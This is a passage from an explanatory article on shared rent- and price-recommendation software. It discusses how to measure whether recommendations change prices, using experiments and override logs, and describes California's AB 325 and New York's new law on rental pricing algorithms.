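A high acceptance rate can also mislead, because managers may be accepting prices they would have chosen anyway. The institute suggests looking instead at the gap between recommended and final prices. The gap is more informative than a count of acceptances but has a similar flaw. In the example the gap is 3, and it would also be 3 if demand had risen and both managers had already planned to charge 33.

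The effect of a price recommendation is the difference between the price the firm charged and the price it would have charged without the recommendation. An experiment can measure this by including a group without the software. Normann and colleagues included such a group and found that recommendations affected prices even though participants often rejected them. After the opening rounds, however, the recommendations lowered prices. Their algorithm recommended a price of 1 after every deviation, so software that never recommended a price war might have a different effect.

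A firm can collect similar evidence about its own managers. At the American metals retailer in the earlier experiment, salespeople entered their own price before they saw the software's. If a landlord's managers did the same, the landlord could use the log to measure how often the recommendations changed the final rent, in which direction and by how much. Such a log could support or undermine a claim of independent pricing. It would not settle the legal question by itself, because managers can all be influenced by the same software without having agreed to anything, and firms that did agree could still record a few overrides to appear independent.

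Some evidence also favours shared pricing software. The American Antitrust Institute acknowledges a finding by Calder-Wang and Kim that rents fell faster in weak markets where more landlords used pricing algorithms. A landlord who accepts a recommendation to cut the rent helps tenants, so even a complete record of accepted recommendations does not establish harm without a comparison between actual rents and what they would otherwise have been.

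### New state laws

Two large states changed their laws in October 2025, and neither state's law treats the freedom to reject a recommendation as a complete defence. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers pricing software in any industry if two or more firms use it and it draws on competitors' data. The law prohibits using or distributing such software as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It separately prohibits coercing another firm into adopting a recommended price, a rule similar to the RealPage judgment's ban on impeding overrides.

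The California law also makes it easier to start a case. Complaints under the state's main antitrust statute no longer have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. A hotel could still point to its overrides as evidence of independence, but it might have to wait until the other side had obtained its pricing records.

New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and applies only to rented homes. It covers software that collects and analyses data from two or more owners and then recommends rents, lease terms or occupancy levels. A landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets or adjusts rents based on such recommendations can break the law even without following any of them exactly. Reducing a recommended increase from 20% to 10%, as the landlord in the institute's example did, would give little protection.
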